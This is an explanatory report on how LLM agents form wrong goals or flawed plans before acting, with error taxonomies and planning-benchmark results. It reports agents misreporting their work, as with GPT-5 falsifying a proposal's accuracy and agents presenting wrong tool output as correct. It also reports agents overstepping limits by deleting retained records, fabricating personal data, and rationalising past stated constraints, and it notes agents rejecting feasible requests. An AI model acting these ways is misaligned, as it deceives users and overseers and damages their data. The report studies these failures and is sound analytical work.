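# Planning failures in LLM agents: wrong goals and flawed plans before the first tool call

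## What happens before an agent's first tool call

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by continuing the text it is given. An agent is an LLM running in a loop, where it can request external functions, read their results and continue from there. Each request to run a function, such as a web search, database query or shell command, is a tool call. The harness is the software that supplies the model's text, runs its tools and controls the loop. Companies use agents to fix software, look up information, handle customer accounts and administer servers.

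Some agent failures begin before the first tool call, when the agent takes on the wrong goal or makes a plan that cannot achieve the right one. People who build and study agents disagree about what determines how often these planning failures happen.

### The loop and the first prompt

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a message to the user or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

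The user may have typed one line ("Add an architecture diagram to the README.md" is Bolin's example). By the time the model receives that line, a good deal of other text stands before it:

- a system message from OpenAI's server;
- definitions of the available tools, each with a name, a description and its parameters;
- standing instructions that ship with the harness, often specific to one model;
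- a description of the sandbox, including which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission;
- any further instructions from the developer or from the user's own files;
- the current folder and the type of shell.

Each message also has a role, which determines how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

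A system prompt is usually the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes its purpose as telling the model what product it is operating in and what it is doing there. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows a template that combines the tool definitions and the developer's system prompt into one system prompt, so a vague tool description is in effect a vague instruction.

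Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also draws on project files, saved memories and "skills" (short guides that it can load when a task needs them), and the user's request is only a small part of its input. These sources can conflict, so the model has to do some interpreting before it can act. In transcripts of its own use, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments".

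### From prompt to goal and plan

The goal is the outcome the agent aims for, and the plan is the series of steps meant to bring it about. Neither has to exist as a separate object. Codex has a built-in tool for recording and updating a written plan, and some systems give planning to a separate component. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) studied frameworks in which a planner breaks the request into sub-tasks, a code generator turns each sub-task into a program, and an executor runs it.

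The plan is often in the model's reasoning, where the operator can see little of it. Codex receives that reasoning as a short summary plus a block of encrypted text. In Bolin's example, the summary mentions the planned diagram, and the next item in the record is a command to print the README file. Developers can see even less when they use Anthropic's interface to force the model to call a tool. According to Anthropic, the model then gives no explanation beforehand, even if the prompt asks for one, so an observer has to infer the plan from the first action.

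Planning researchers distinguish actions that inspect the world from actions that change it. Printing a README is the first kind, so it is a fairly harmless way to start. An agent that plans only to look first and then decide may have a good plan, but its choice of what to inspect still depends on some idea of the goal.

### What makes a plan valid

For plans that do commit to a series of actions, computer science has an exact standard. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, take it from classical planning and use it to test language models. A planning task is a tuple

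Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩

where S is the set of states the world can be in, A the set of actions, s₀ the initial state and G the set of goal states. The initial state lies outside G, since otherwise there would be nothing to do. The transition function γ takes a state and an action and returns the next state. It is a partial function, meaning that for some pairs it has no value, and this is how the definition handles preconditions: the facts that must hold before an agent can take an action. An action a is applicable in a state s when γ(s, a) has a value.

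A plan is a sequence of actions π = ⟨a₁, …, a_T⟩. Starting from state s₀, each action produces a new state, s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t). The plan is executable if each action a_t is applicable in s_{t−1}, and valid if s_T also belongs to G. A validator, a program that applies explicit rules without a language model's judgement, can check both conditions. Some tasks have no valid plan, and the correct response is then to report that.

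Suppose an operator asks an agent to free 100 GB on a server. The system prompt contains a company rule that transaction records must stay on the server for seven years. The server also holds a 120 GB backup, which the agent may move to a second machine. The relevant actions are copying the backup, checking the copy, and deleting the original. A precondition of deleting the original is that the copy has passed its check. The plan ⟨copy, check, delete⟩ is therefore valid, but ⟨copy, delete, check⟩ fails at the second action because the copy has not yet been checked.

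A real server would not stop it there, because the delete command only needs the file to exist and the agent to have permission. Checking the copy first is a precondition only if somebody has written it into the task. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote such rules into their test environment, where the first inapplicable action ends the run. They reason that such an action would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible in a deployed system.

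### Four failures on one server

The same job can go wrong in four different ways.

The agent may ignore the rule on keeping records. It looks for the largest old files, finds six-year-old transaction records, and deletes them. This is a goal error because the agent set out to free 100 GB by any means, which is not what the company asked for. In the formal terms above, it replaced G with a larger set that includes states in which the records are gone. Its plan may well be valid for that larger set, and a validator that used the agent's version of the goal would pass it.

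The agent might instead follow the rule but plan to delete the backup before checking the copy. This is a plan error because the goal is right but the steps break a constraint. If the copy is corrupt, the company has no backup.

An agent with a sound plan can still mistype a path when it writes the delete command, which is an execution failure. The command does nothing if the mistyped path doesn't exist, but it may delete the wrong directory if the path points to one.

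In the last case, a tool returns a disk report that is a day out of date. The agent reads that 100 GB are free and stops too early. *When Agents Go Wrong*, a lesson for newcomers to language models, classifies this as a trust failure, separate from planning and execution failures, because the agent chose the right tool and called it correctly.

Wrong goals and flawed plans are harder to tell apart than the example suggests. If the agent meant to keep the records but one of its steps deleted some of them anyway, the error is in the plan, not the goal. Someone who sees only the delete command cannot tell which of the two was wrong. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a test suite for agents' planning abilities, has a separate category for misunderstanding the goal, but one sample can fall under several of its six categories.

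In the strict sense, a planning failure is an error present before the first tool call. If an agent bases its plan on yesterday's disk figure from its stored notes, the failure counts as a plan error even though stale data caused it. Many researchers use the term more broadly, to include errors that arise later. Lu and colleagues, for instance, include a planner that endlessly repeats a sub-task that has already failed. Counts from different studies therefore do not always measure the same thing.

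### Mistakes and slips

Psychologists drew a similar line for people long before language models existed. Norman (1980), in *Errors in Human Performance*, a report for the US military, classified errors made in or before forming an intention to act as mistakes, and errors in carrying it out as slips. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, built a theory of slips from roughly 1,000 recorded incidents. In one example, a driver means to go to the fish store but follows the usual route home and arrives without fish. The article excludes errors in determining goals and making decisions because they are not slips.

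Norman changed where he drew the line between mistakes and slips, though. In the 1980 report he classed misreading a situation as a mistake, but in the 1981 article he called it a "mode error", a kind of slip, as when someone types the word "edit" into a text editor that is in command mode and destroys the manuscript. The 1980 classification is more useful for agents, because a misread situation can spoil the goal or the plan before any tool runs.

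The psychologist James Reason's 1990 definition of a mistake, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces, fits agents even better. He defines a mistake as a failure in selecting an objective or in specifying the means to achieve it, whether or not the actions then run according to plan. The first kind of failure is a goal error, and the second is a plan error. Reason also separates slips from lapses, which are failures of memory. His later chapter, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, gives medical examples. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney patients need an adjusted dose of a certain antibiotic has made a mistake, even if the prescription is clearly written.

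If an agent starts with the retention rule but loses track of it a hundred steps later, the error is closer to a lapse and is not strictly a planning failure. The comparison with people helps identify the stage at which an error occurs, but it doesn't explain what inside a language model produces the error.

### Why the early errors matter

An agent can carry out every later step perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal. Norman's account of how people catch their own slips helps explain why nothing may interrupt it. People notice a slip by comparing their action with their intention, so if the intention itself is wrong, the comparison shows no error. Norman describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window". The baffled passenger asked what to do, and the driver repeated the request several times with the same wrong word. Norman suggests that the driver was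 monitoring whether the word came out properly, a level at which the error did not show.

After deleting the records, the agent on the server runs a disk report, finds 100 GB free, and tells the operator that the job is done. In the basic loop, the turn ends when the model writes that message, and no separate step compares the result with what the company wanted. By contrast, a mistyped path often produces an error message, which the harness feeds back to the model so it can try again.

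Reason makes the same point about people in a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes. He says mistakes are much harder to detect than slips, can go unnoticed for long periods, and remain open to debate even after someone finds them. With an agent, people might debate whether anyone told it that the rule covered those files. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) warns that planning errors happen "off the spreadsheet", so a tool that scans the finished file will probably find little trace of them.

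*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites 1,794 annotated runs by coding agents, in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. This is some direct evidence of delay in agents, but it is weaker evidence about planning, because an error early in a run can still come after the first tool call. Lu and colleagues go further and hold that the planner's output "largely determines the success of the overall framework", because the planner's sub-tasks directly guide the components that come after it.

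That reasoning is sound for a fixed pipeline. It is weaker for an agent that revises its plan as results come in, since a tool result may reveal a bad plan in time for the agent to correct it. Tool results are fairly likely to reveal a plan error, because the steps stop working, but they may never reveal a goal error.

### The common teaching and three views

Preventing these errors matters a great deal if later steps cannot be relied on to expose them. *When Agents Go Wrong*, a lesson for newcomers, recommends timeouts, step limits and human oversight for execution, but says that the quality of the model and its system prompt matters most for preventing planning failures. The lesson gives no measurements to support this claim and does not separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt, though the two could differ greatly. The claim also leaves out checks that a developer might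 place between a plan and its execution.

One view is that whether an agent starts with the right goal and a sound plan depends mostly on the model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, for example, found that planning performance varied more across models than across prompting strategies or agent architectures. Another view is that it depends mostly on the instructions, because even a capable model can only pursue the goal that its prompt conveys. Anthropic advises developers who build their own harness to spend a lot of their time on the system prompt. A third view is that it depends mostly on planning stages and outside checks, since a validator can reject a bad plan whichever model wrote it and whatever prompt it had.

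## How goals and plans go wrong

Agents that fail before they act do so in a fairly small number of ways. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, give useful examples from HORIZON, their tests for agents that browse websites, run shell commands, control robot arms and query databases. The examples don't show how common each error is. Some of the errors arose partway through a run, but an agent could make any of them in its first plan.

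### Taking on the wrong goal

A user asks a database agent to "show churned users", meaning customers who have left. Companies define churn in different ways, and the user doesn't specify a definition. The agent takes it to mean anyone who has not logged in for 30 days, which is not how this organisation defines it. The query runs and returns a plausible list. The agent needed some definition to write the query, but it should have looked for the company's own or asked for it instead of using a common default.

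Defaults can also come from the software. In a case from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate computers, GPT-4.1 had to share notes with a person the user hardly knew. The instruction did not specify an access level, and the agent left the setting at "Full Access", although how little the user knew this person was a clue to the right setting.

In another case from the same study, GPT-5 received a vague instruction to ensure a proposal's acceptance. It deleted the section on weaknesses and changed the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%. Most people would assume the proposal had to stay truthful, but nobody had written that down. The agent's goal was therefore broader than the user's, as with the agent that freed disk space by deleting transaction records.

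*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) tests agents against simulated users who behave in different ways. It describes how agents tend to settle on the first plausible interpretation they produce, which makes such errors worse. A user can expose this tendency without saying anything false, just by not volunteering a correction.

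Agents sometimes replace the requested task with a more familiar one, even when the request is complete. A user tells a robot agent to put a block in the mismatching bowl, and it puts a red block in the red bowl. Wang and colleagues attribute errors of this kind to overgeneralising from common patterns in training. By this explanation, coloured blocks and bowls lead the agent to match colours, the usual version of the exercise, whatever the instruction says. This is plausible but inferred from the agent's behaviour. The agent may simply have failed to interpret "mismatching", and the study also lists the case under that explanation.

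An agent can also get the main task right but drop a constraint. In a HORIZON case, a user wants to change the permissions on a set of files "except those of mine". The agent runs chmod, the shell command that sets who may read, write or run a file, on everything. Wang and colleagues classify this as both a misread instruction, because the agent misinterpreted the exception, and a planning error, because it should have found out which files were eligible before changing any.

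They also describe an agent that remembers the exception but guesses which files belong to the user instead of checking who owns them. Its goal is right, but its plan depends on that guess.

An agent can drop a constraint even after noticing it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, describes a pattern it calls "half-acknowledgment", in which the agent identifies a constraint and then rationalises going ahead. In another pattern, the agent reads a sign that something is restricted and ignores it. Someone reading the agent's reasoning might catch the rationalisation, but would have much less to go on if the agent never mentioned the restriction. These patterns come from a close reading of 25 cases, which shows that the behaviour occurs but little more.

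Instructions can also conflict. A HORIZON web agent has to submit a contact form that requires a name and an email address, but its instructions include the rule "do not invent personal info". It has no details to enter, so it can't do both. The agent makes up a name and an email address to finish the task, when it should ask for the details or stop.

Other conflicts are milder. Anthropic found a single Claude Code request with instructions to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments. An agent can follow both by putting the documentation in a separate file. Ranking messages by role settles some of the harder conflicts, since a system message outranks a user's request, but it cannot settle those within one message. *TRAIL* (2025), a study of errors in agents' records, notes that a model may also fail to distinguish instructions in its prompt from instructions that merely appear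 in data. If a project file loaded at the start of a session contained such an instruction, the agent might take on a goal that nobody gave it.

Finally, an agent may accept a goal that it cannot reach. For example, a user asks for a product field that the website does not have, and the agent invents a plausible value. *Agent Planning Benchmark* includes 400 impossible tasks, and the only correct answer to each is to reject it. They were made from solvable tasks by adding contradictory constraints, withholding information, making an image inaccessible or removing a necessary tool.

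If an agent accepts an impossible goal, any plan that appears to reach it must contain at least one step that cannot work. An agent may also skip the steps altogether. In one case in *AgentAbstain*, the agent made no tool calls and fabricated its whole response. But an agent that simply rejected more requests would more often decline tasks it should do, a mistake that *AgentAbstain* also found.

### A plan for three blocks

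Errors in plans are easiest to see in a small world where every rule is explicit. Three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table. A sits on B, and C stands by itself. A robot hand can hold one block at a time, and it can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is to have B on C.

The shortest valid plan has four actions:

| Action | What must hold first | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
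| Lift A off B | The hand is empty and nothing is on A | The hand holds A, and B is clear |
| Put A on the table | The hand holds A | The hand is empty |
| Pick up B | The hand is empty and nothing is on B | The hand holds B |
| Put B on C | The hand holds B and nothing is on C | B is on C |

A hasty plan would be to pick up B and put it on C, but this fails at the first action because A is on top of B. The goal is right and both actions belong in the valid plan, but the plan leaves out moving A off B first. A HORIZON robot agent made much the same mistake when it tried to stack blocks before clearing the base area.

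Another bad plan would be to lift A off B and then immediately pick up B. B is now clear, but the hand still holds A. This also happened in HORIZON. Wang and colleagues gave each robot agent a list of four basic actions and the positions of three cubes. The agent wrote its entire plan before anything moved, so an impossible sequence in that plan is strictly a planning failure. In one plan, the right arm grasps a cube, grasps a second while still holding the first, and then moves towards another cube, again without releasing anything.

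A plan with a subtler flaw is to lift A off B, put A on C, pick up B, and put B on C. It also has four actions, and the first three work, but the last fails because A is now on C. The mistake was the second action, which was possible at the time and looked helpful because it emptied the hand. Someone who checked only whether each action was possible when the robot took it would not find the fault until the fourth action.

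A plan can also be fully executable and still miss the goal. If the agent lifts A off B, puts A on the table and stops, it has broken no rule, but it hasn't put B on C as the goal requires.

### Why a bad plan can read well

The plan "Pick up B and place it on C" is valid when blocks B and C are both clear, but not when A is on top of B. The wording is the same in both cases, and the flaw depends on how the blocks are arranged, which the plan doesn't mention.

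A conventional planning program stores a description of the current state and updates it after every action. It cannot pick up B while its record shows A on top of it. A language model working alone has no such separate record, so to write a sound third step, it has to work out the state after the first two steps from the preceding text. If it gets this wrong, nothing stops it, and it can go on writing just as fluently.

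*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, reports that agents can produce plans that seem plausible but are logically flawed or unsupported. It also notes that agents tend to respond with too much confidence when a planning problem is beyond their knowledge. A plan's confident tone is therefore not a reliable sign that it will work.

A model can write out the state after each step, for example "A is on the table, the hand is empty, B is clear". The model can then refer back to this state, and a reader can check it. The written state may still be wrong, because the model generates it too.

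The three-block task is small enough to check at a glance, but in a real task, many of the relevant facts are not in the prompt. The server agent from the previous section might write a neat plan to copy a backup to a second machine without information about how much space that machine has.

### Wrong order, missing work and unsuitable tools

Many real systems enforce far fewer rules than the blocks world does. A HORIZON agent planning a database migration drops the backup before it has finished transferring the data. The database allows this, and if the transfer succeeds, nobody may notice the mistake. If the transfer fails, there is no way to recover. Such a plan could work many times before causing damage, so it is hard to find by looking at results.

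A plan can also put dependent steps in the wrong order, which the survey of agent hallucinations calls "sub-intention disorder". The agent then reaches a step without the information an earlier step should have produced, and may make it up.

Other plans leave out part of the work. In a HORIZON database task, the user wanted several statistics about high schools in Amador County, including enrolment, a breakdown of charter schools, test scores, the largest school and the number of high-poverty schools. The agent wrote a single query that only counted the high-poverty schools. The user had asked for that number, so a quick check that the answer was on topic would not have caught the omission. *Agent Planning Benchmark* classifies failing to cover all the required sub-tasks as a separate error from misunderstanding the goal.

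A plan can also fail because it relies on the wrong tool. In one run reported in *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an agent answering a question with web tools kept trying to open a Wikipedia page with a tool that the site blocked. It had another tool that could read the page. Choosing the blocked tool at the start may be an understandable planning error, but continuing to use it after the site blocked it is a failure to revise the plan, which falls outside the strict definition of a planning failure.

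Agents have more chances to choose the wrong tool when more tools are available. *Agent Planning Benchmark* tests this by adding two to ten irrelevant tools that resemble the useful ones. GPT-5's rate of correct whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4% with the added tools. When it chose only its next action or next few actions and could see earlier results, its accuracy fell much less, from 85.3% to 78.7%. The paper's explanation is that a whole plan requires many selections at once, and one bad selection can spoil the steps that depend on it.

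A plan may call for a tool that does not exist. Wang and colleagues include invented APIs among agents' false assumptions. If the harness checks tool names, the call will fail immediately and the agent can try something else. Calling a real tool that is wrong for the task can be more dangerous because it returns a result. *AgentAbstain* found agents that used the wrong tool and presented the output as if it were correct.

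Invented facts can affect a plan in much the same way. One HORIZON agent assumes that every table in a database has a column named created_at and keeps building queries around it or similar names. The assumption is reasonable in that many databases have such a column. The agent could easily check the table definitions, but if it is sure the column exists, it has no reason to plan that step.

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent coordinating several others wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned its next steps on that basis. Those steps might have been sensible if the file had been there. This error came after the run had started, but an agent can make the same kind of mistake before its first tool call if it assumes that a file, permission or account already exists.

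### How small errors add up

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes will often produce a flawed plan if the plan is long enough. Suppose that each step has probability p of being right, and that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one step makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. If a single error is enough to ruin the plan, the probability that a plan of n steps is sound is

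P(sound) = pⁿ

With p = 0.99, a 16-step plan is sound about 85% of the time, since 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85, and a 200-step plan about 13% of the time. Raising p to 0.999 removes nine errors out of ten. The 200-step figure is then about 82%, and the plan length at which half of all plans are flawed rises from about 69 steps to about 693.

The formula shows why length matters, but real errors are often related. An agent that wrongly assumes there is a created_at column may repeat the mistake in every query. In an extreme case, an agent might misread the task once in every 100 plans, get every step wrong when it does, and make no other errors. Each step would still be right 99% of the time, but 99% of its 200-step plans would be sound, rather than the 13% the formula gives.

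Errors can also be spread so that as many plans as possible contain one. For 16-step plans, this makes little difference. With a 1% error rate at each step, at most 16% of plans can contain an error, so at least 84% must be sound however the errors are related. But 200-step plans average two errors each, enough for every plan to contain at least one. The error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how reliable long plans will be, since a 1% rate is compatible with anywhere from none to 99% of 200-step plans being sound.

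The chance of an error may also change with the length of the task. In HORIZON's robot tests, a GPT-5 model succeeded on about 93% of the shortest tasks, then on 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew longer. Even if each level doubled the number of subtasks, independent errors at the initial rate would predict about 86%, 74% and 54%. The results come from three runs that varied a good deal, and a robot can drop a block even when the plan is sound, but the fall is much too steep for the simple formula with a constant p. One plausible reason is that a longer plan has more dependencies to track, which makes each step harder to get right.

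Agents can also recover from some errors. In a run that Barke and colleagues examined, a web-browsing agent could not retrieve a PDF, and the coordinating agent recovered by switching to an agent that handled files. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the file agent tried to read from a path that did not exist. Across 44 failed runs of the same system, Magentic-One, annotators marked 295 failures but identified only one in each run as decisive.

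An agent can recover from an error only if it receives feedback and has a chance to use it. The formula therefore fits plans that an agent writes in full and then carries out without checking the results, like the HORIZON robot plans, better than plans that it revises after each result. The formula is least useful for goal errors, because completing more steps successfully doesn't correct a wrong definition of "churned users".

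### How researchers classify the errors

Researchers have published many lists of agent errors that classify misunderstood goals, missing information and faulty plans differently, so a count of "planning errors" depends on which failures the researchers include in that category.

Barke and colleagues use nine categories:

- failure to follow instructions or the agreed plan;
- invention of new information;
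- invalid tool calls;
- misinterpretation of a tool's output;
- intent–plan misalignment;
- under-specified user intent;
- a request that no available tool can carry out;
- a block by safety rules or access restrictions;
- system failure.

Annotators find the first error from which the agent never recovers and use a checklist to give it exactly one of these labels. For under-specified intent, they have to name a specific piece of information that the agent needed and confirm that it appeared nowhere in the evidence up to that point. They also have to confirm that the agent failed because it went ahead without the information or did not ask for it. If the information was available but the agent misunderstood it, the label is intent–plan misalignment.

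This works well for clear cases, but "churned users" fits two categories because the company's definition was missing and the agent made one up. An annotator who can assign only one label has to decide which was the main reason for the failure.

The boundary between goals and plans is less clear. In their list of categories, Barke and colleagues define intent–plan misalignment as misreading the user's goal or constraints and so producing an incorrect plan, which is a goal error. Elsewhere, they describe it as forming the wrong plan from the correct intent, which is a plan error. The checklist follows the first definition. An agent that knows B must end up on C but tries to pick up B too soon would get the label only under the second. An annotator using the checklist might instead treat the missing step as a failure to follow the required plan.

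Wang and colleagues use seven categories and allow a run to have several. Their "instruction" category combines the user's mistakes with the agent's, since it includes both requests that are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible and clear requests that the agent only partly understood. Their "planning error" category covers bad sub-plans and also single actions that are badly formed, such as a command with a syntax error, which would be execution failures in this report's terms.

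*Agent Planning Benchmark* has separate error categories for misunderstanding the goal, breaking a constraint, and faulty logic, which includes missing prerequisites and steps in the wrong order. It treats a request that lacks essential information as unsolvable and tests whether the model rejects it, rather than having an error category for missing information.

*MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025) has separate categories for planning failure, misunderstanding the demand, and false beliefs about the environment, the user or the task. This is close to the distinction between goals and plans, except that "planning failure" also includes subgoals that do not fit the original objective. Annotators gave each failed run only one label, so a run in which a false belief led to a bad plan had to be labeled as one or the other.

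*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies reasoning failures by what happened to the information. It may have been missing from the model's input, overlooked in the history, or irrelevant or misleading. In other cases, the agent didn't follow its instructions. These categories suggest different repairs, since adding information helps only if it was missing. But there is no specific category for a plan that has the facts right but puts the steps in the wrong order.

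*PreFlect* has only three categories of error, all of which a better plan could avoid: failing to verify an answer against every constraint in the question, persisting with an ineffective tool, and relying on search snippets or summaries without properly checking the content. None covers a misread or incomplete request.

The way the researchers built the list helps explain this. They ran an agent three times on each of 100 questions and kept the 32 on which it had both succeeded and failed. A language model compared those runs and produced 68 diagnoses, which it merged into four types. The researchers then dropped one type, poor search queries, because it concerned individual actions more than planning. Since the agent had answered every remaining question correctly at least once, it must have been able to find enough information to do so. If a question had lacked an essential fact, the agent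 would probably have failed every time, and the researchers would have excluded the question.

The table places three of the HORIZON examples in each of these six schemes. Wang and colleagues placed the examples in their own scheme, and the other placements follow from the published definitions.

| Source of the categories | "Churned users" read as no login in 30 days | Block put in the matching bowl | Blocks stacked before the base is clear |
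|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, HORIZON | Instruction | Instruction or false assumption | Planning error |
| Barke and colleagues | Under-specified intent or invented information | Intent–plan misalignment | Plan adherence or intent–plan misalignment |
| *Agent Planning Benchmark* | Failure to reject an unsolvable task | Goal misunderstanding, constraint violation or both | Logic error |
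| Zhang and colleagues | Demand misunderstanding or false belief | Demand misunderstanding | Planning failure |
| Bi and colleagues | Insufficient context | Instruction not followed | No specific category |
| *PreFlect* | No specific category | Closest to insufficient constraint verification | No specific category |

Broader schemes can hide the distinction completely. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a single category for misunderstanding the task, framing it wrongly, drawing an invalid inference and giving reasons that do not support the answer. *TRAIL* classifies both misunderstood tasks and badly chosen tools as reasoning errors, separate from "planning and coordination" errors. Counting only the latter as planning failures would miss many of the errors described above. Lu and colleagues sort failures by the phase in which they occur, so their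 "planning" label shows when an error occurred but not necessarily what caused it.

*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* excludes failures caused by missing information, because it counts only decisions that the agent could have avoided. It does count, for example, an agent's rejection of a feasible request because the agent wrongly infers that the requested combination is not allowed. The exclusion makes sense for a study of how a user's behaviour changes an agent's decisions, but less sense for a company that wants to know how often its agents act on incomplete requests, because it removes the cases the company most needs to count.

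Agreement between annotators does not settle which scheme is best, because they could agree just as well on a category that contains both goal errors and plan errors. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Barke and colleagues report an average of 0.89 on 30 runs, and Wang and colleagues report 0.61 on 40. The higher figure suggests that annotators can apply the nine categories consistently, at least when they share a checklist and need only one label for each run.

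## The view that the model decides

If the model determines how often agents fail before they act, a better model should reduce those failures even when the prompt and the harness stay the same. Researchers have tested this several times and found that better models make far fewer plan errors. Most of these tests state the goal outright, though, so they provide much less evidence about goal errors.

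### When models could not plan

Early claims that language models could plan rested mostly on everyday tasks. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) pointed out that it is hard to tell on such tasks whether a model is working out a plan or retrieving one from its training text. They used puzzles from planning competitions instead, because software can generate new problems and check every answer. These puzzles included Blocksworld, a larger version of the three-block task in the previous section, and Logistics, which involves delivering packages.

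*PlanBench* has eight kinds of test. The first two require a valid plan and an optimal one. The other six cover related skills, such as judging whether a given plan will work, predicting its results, and replanning after an unexpected change. Valmeekam and colleagues also made versions that replace the names of actions and objects with misleading words or random strings. A conventional planning program uses only the rules, so new names don't affect it. If a model does much worse with the new names, it was probably relying on the original words.

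Two years later, models still did badly. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested them on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%, and GPT-4 solved about 35%. When the researchers disguised the same problems with misleading names, no ordinary model reached 5%. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back.

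The same paper also tests one of the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview, which had come out a week earlier. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of a version with random strings. It solved only 23.6% of a set of longer problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made 100 of the short problems impossible, o1-preview wrote a full plan for 54 of them anyway.

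o1-preview was also expensive, at $42.12 per hundred problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added scheduling problems and similarly concluded that o1 was a significant improvement but was expensive to run and gave no guarantee that its plans were correct.

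### From no solved tasks to 245

The clearest evidence that models have improved since then is in Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The domains include stacking blocks, running an elevator, delivering packages and coordinating planetary rovers. The tasks are far harder than those in *PlanBench*. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some known solutions have more than 1,000 steps.

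Every model received the same prompt, which contained the rules and the task in a formal planning language, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools. A validator called VAL checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three conventional planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. These planners had a limit of 30 minutes per task.

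| System | Tasks solved out of 360 | Solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

The prompt was the same throughout and there was almost no harness, so neither can explain the rise from 0 to 245. That makes this very direct evidence for the model view. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's jump over GPT-4.1 probably comes from its training for reasoning problems. That seems likely, although successive models tend to differ in other ways too.

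Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner is small and uneven. In Spanner, a domain about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, it solved all 45 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. But in Rovers it solved only 16 tasks, while LAMA solved 34. The models did especially well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats.

A conventional planner that cannot solve a task returns no plan, but a language model may return one that doesn't work. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 tasks unsolved, and an agent without a validator might have started carrying out some of its plans for them.

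The planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. For a problem already written in formal rules, a conventional planner is therefore usually the sensible choice. Agents rarely get such problems, because their requests come in ordinary language and somebody would first have to translate them into formal rules.

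### Dependence on familiar wording

The runs with meaningless names repeat the old *PlanBench* test on harder problems, with a random string in place of every name. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of the tasks it had solved with the original names, GPT-5 lost 26%, Gemini 3 Pro lost 13% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. The best models still do better with meaningful names, but they no longer depend on them much.

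One possible explanation is that the models recognise the disguised domains. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, for example recognising a box-pushing puzzle on a grid as Sokoban. If recognition were keeping its score up, it should have lost fewer tasks in those four domains than in the other four. It lost seven in each group, which suggests that recognition was not the main reason its score held up.

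Weaker models are more sensitive to vocabulary. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time with more of the names replaced by nonsense. Its rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 40.0% when all the names were replaced. The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible. With 40 problems, the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the difficulty came from the vocabulary because the problems had not changed.

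This could matter for agents because companies often give their internal tools and database columns obscure names. A developer can sometimes fix this by renaming them or explaining the names in the prompt. The results above suggest that a stronger model would need less of this help.

### Plans for ordinary requests

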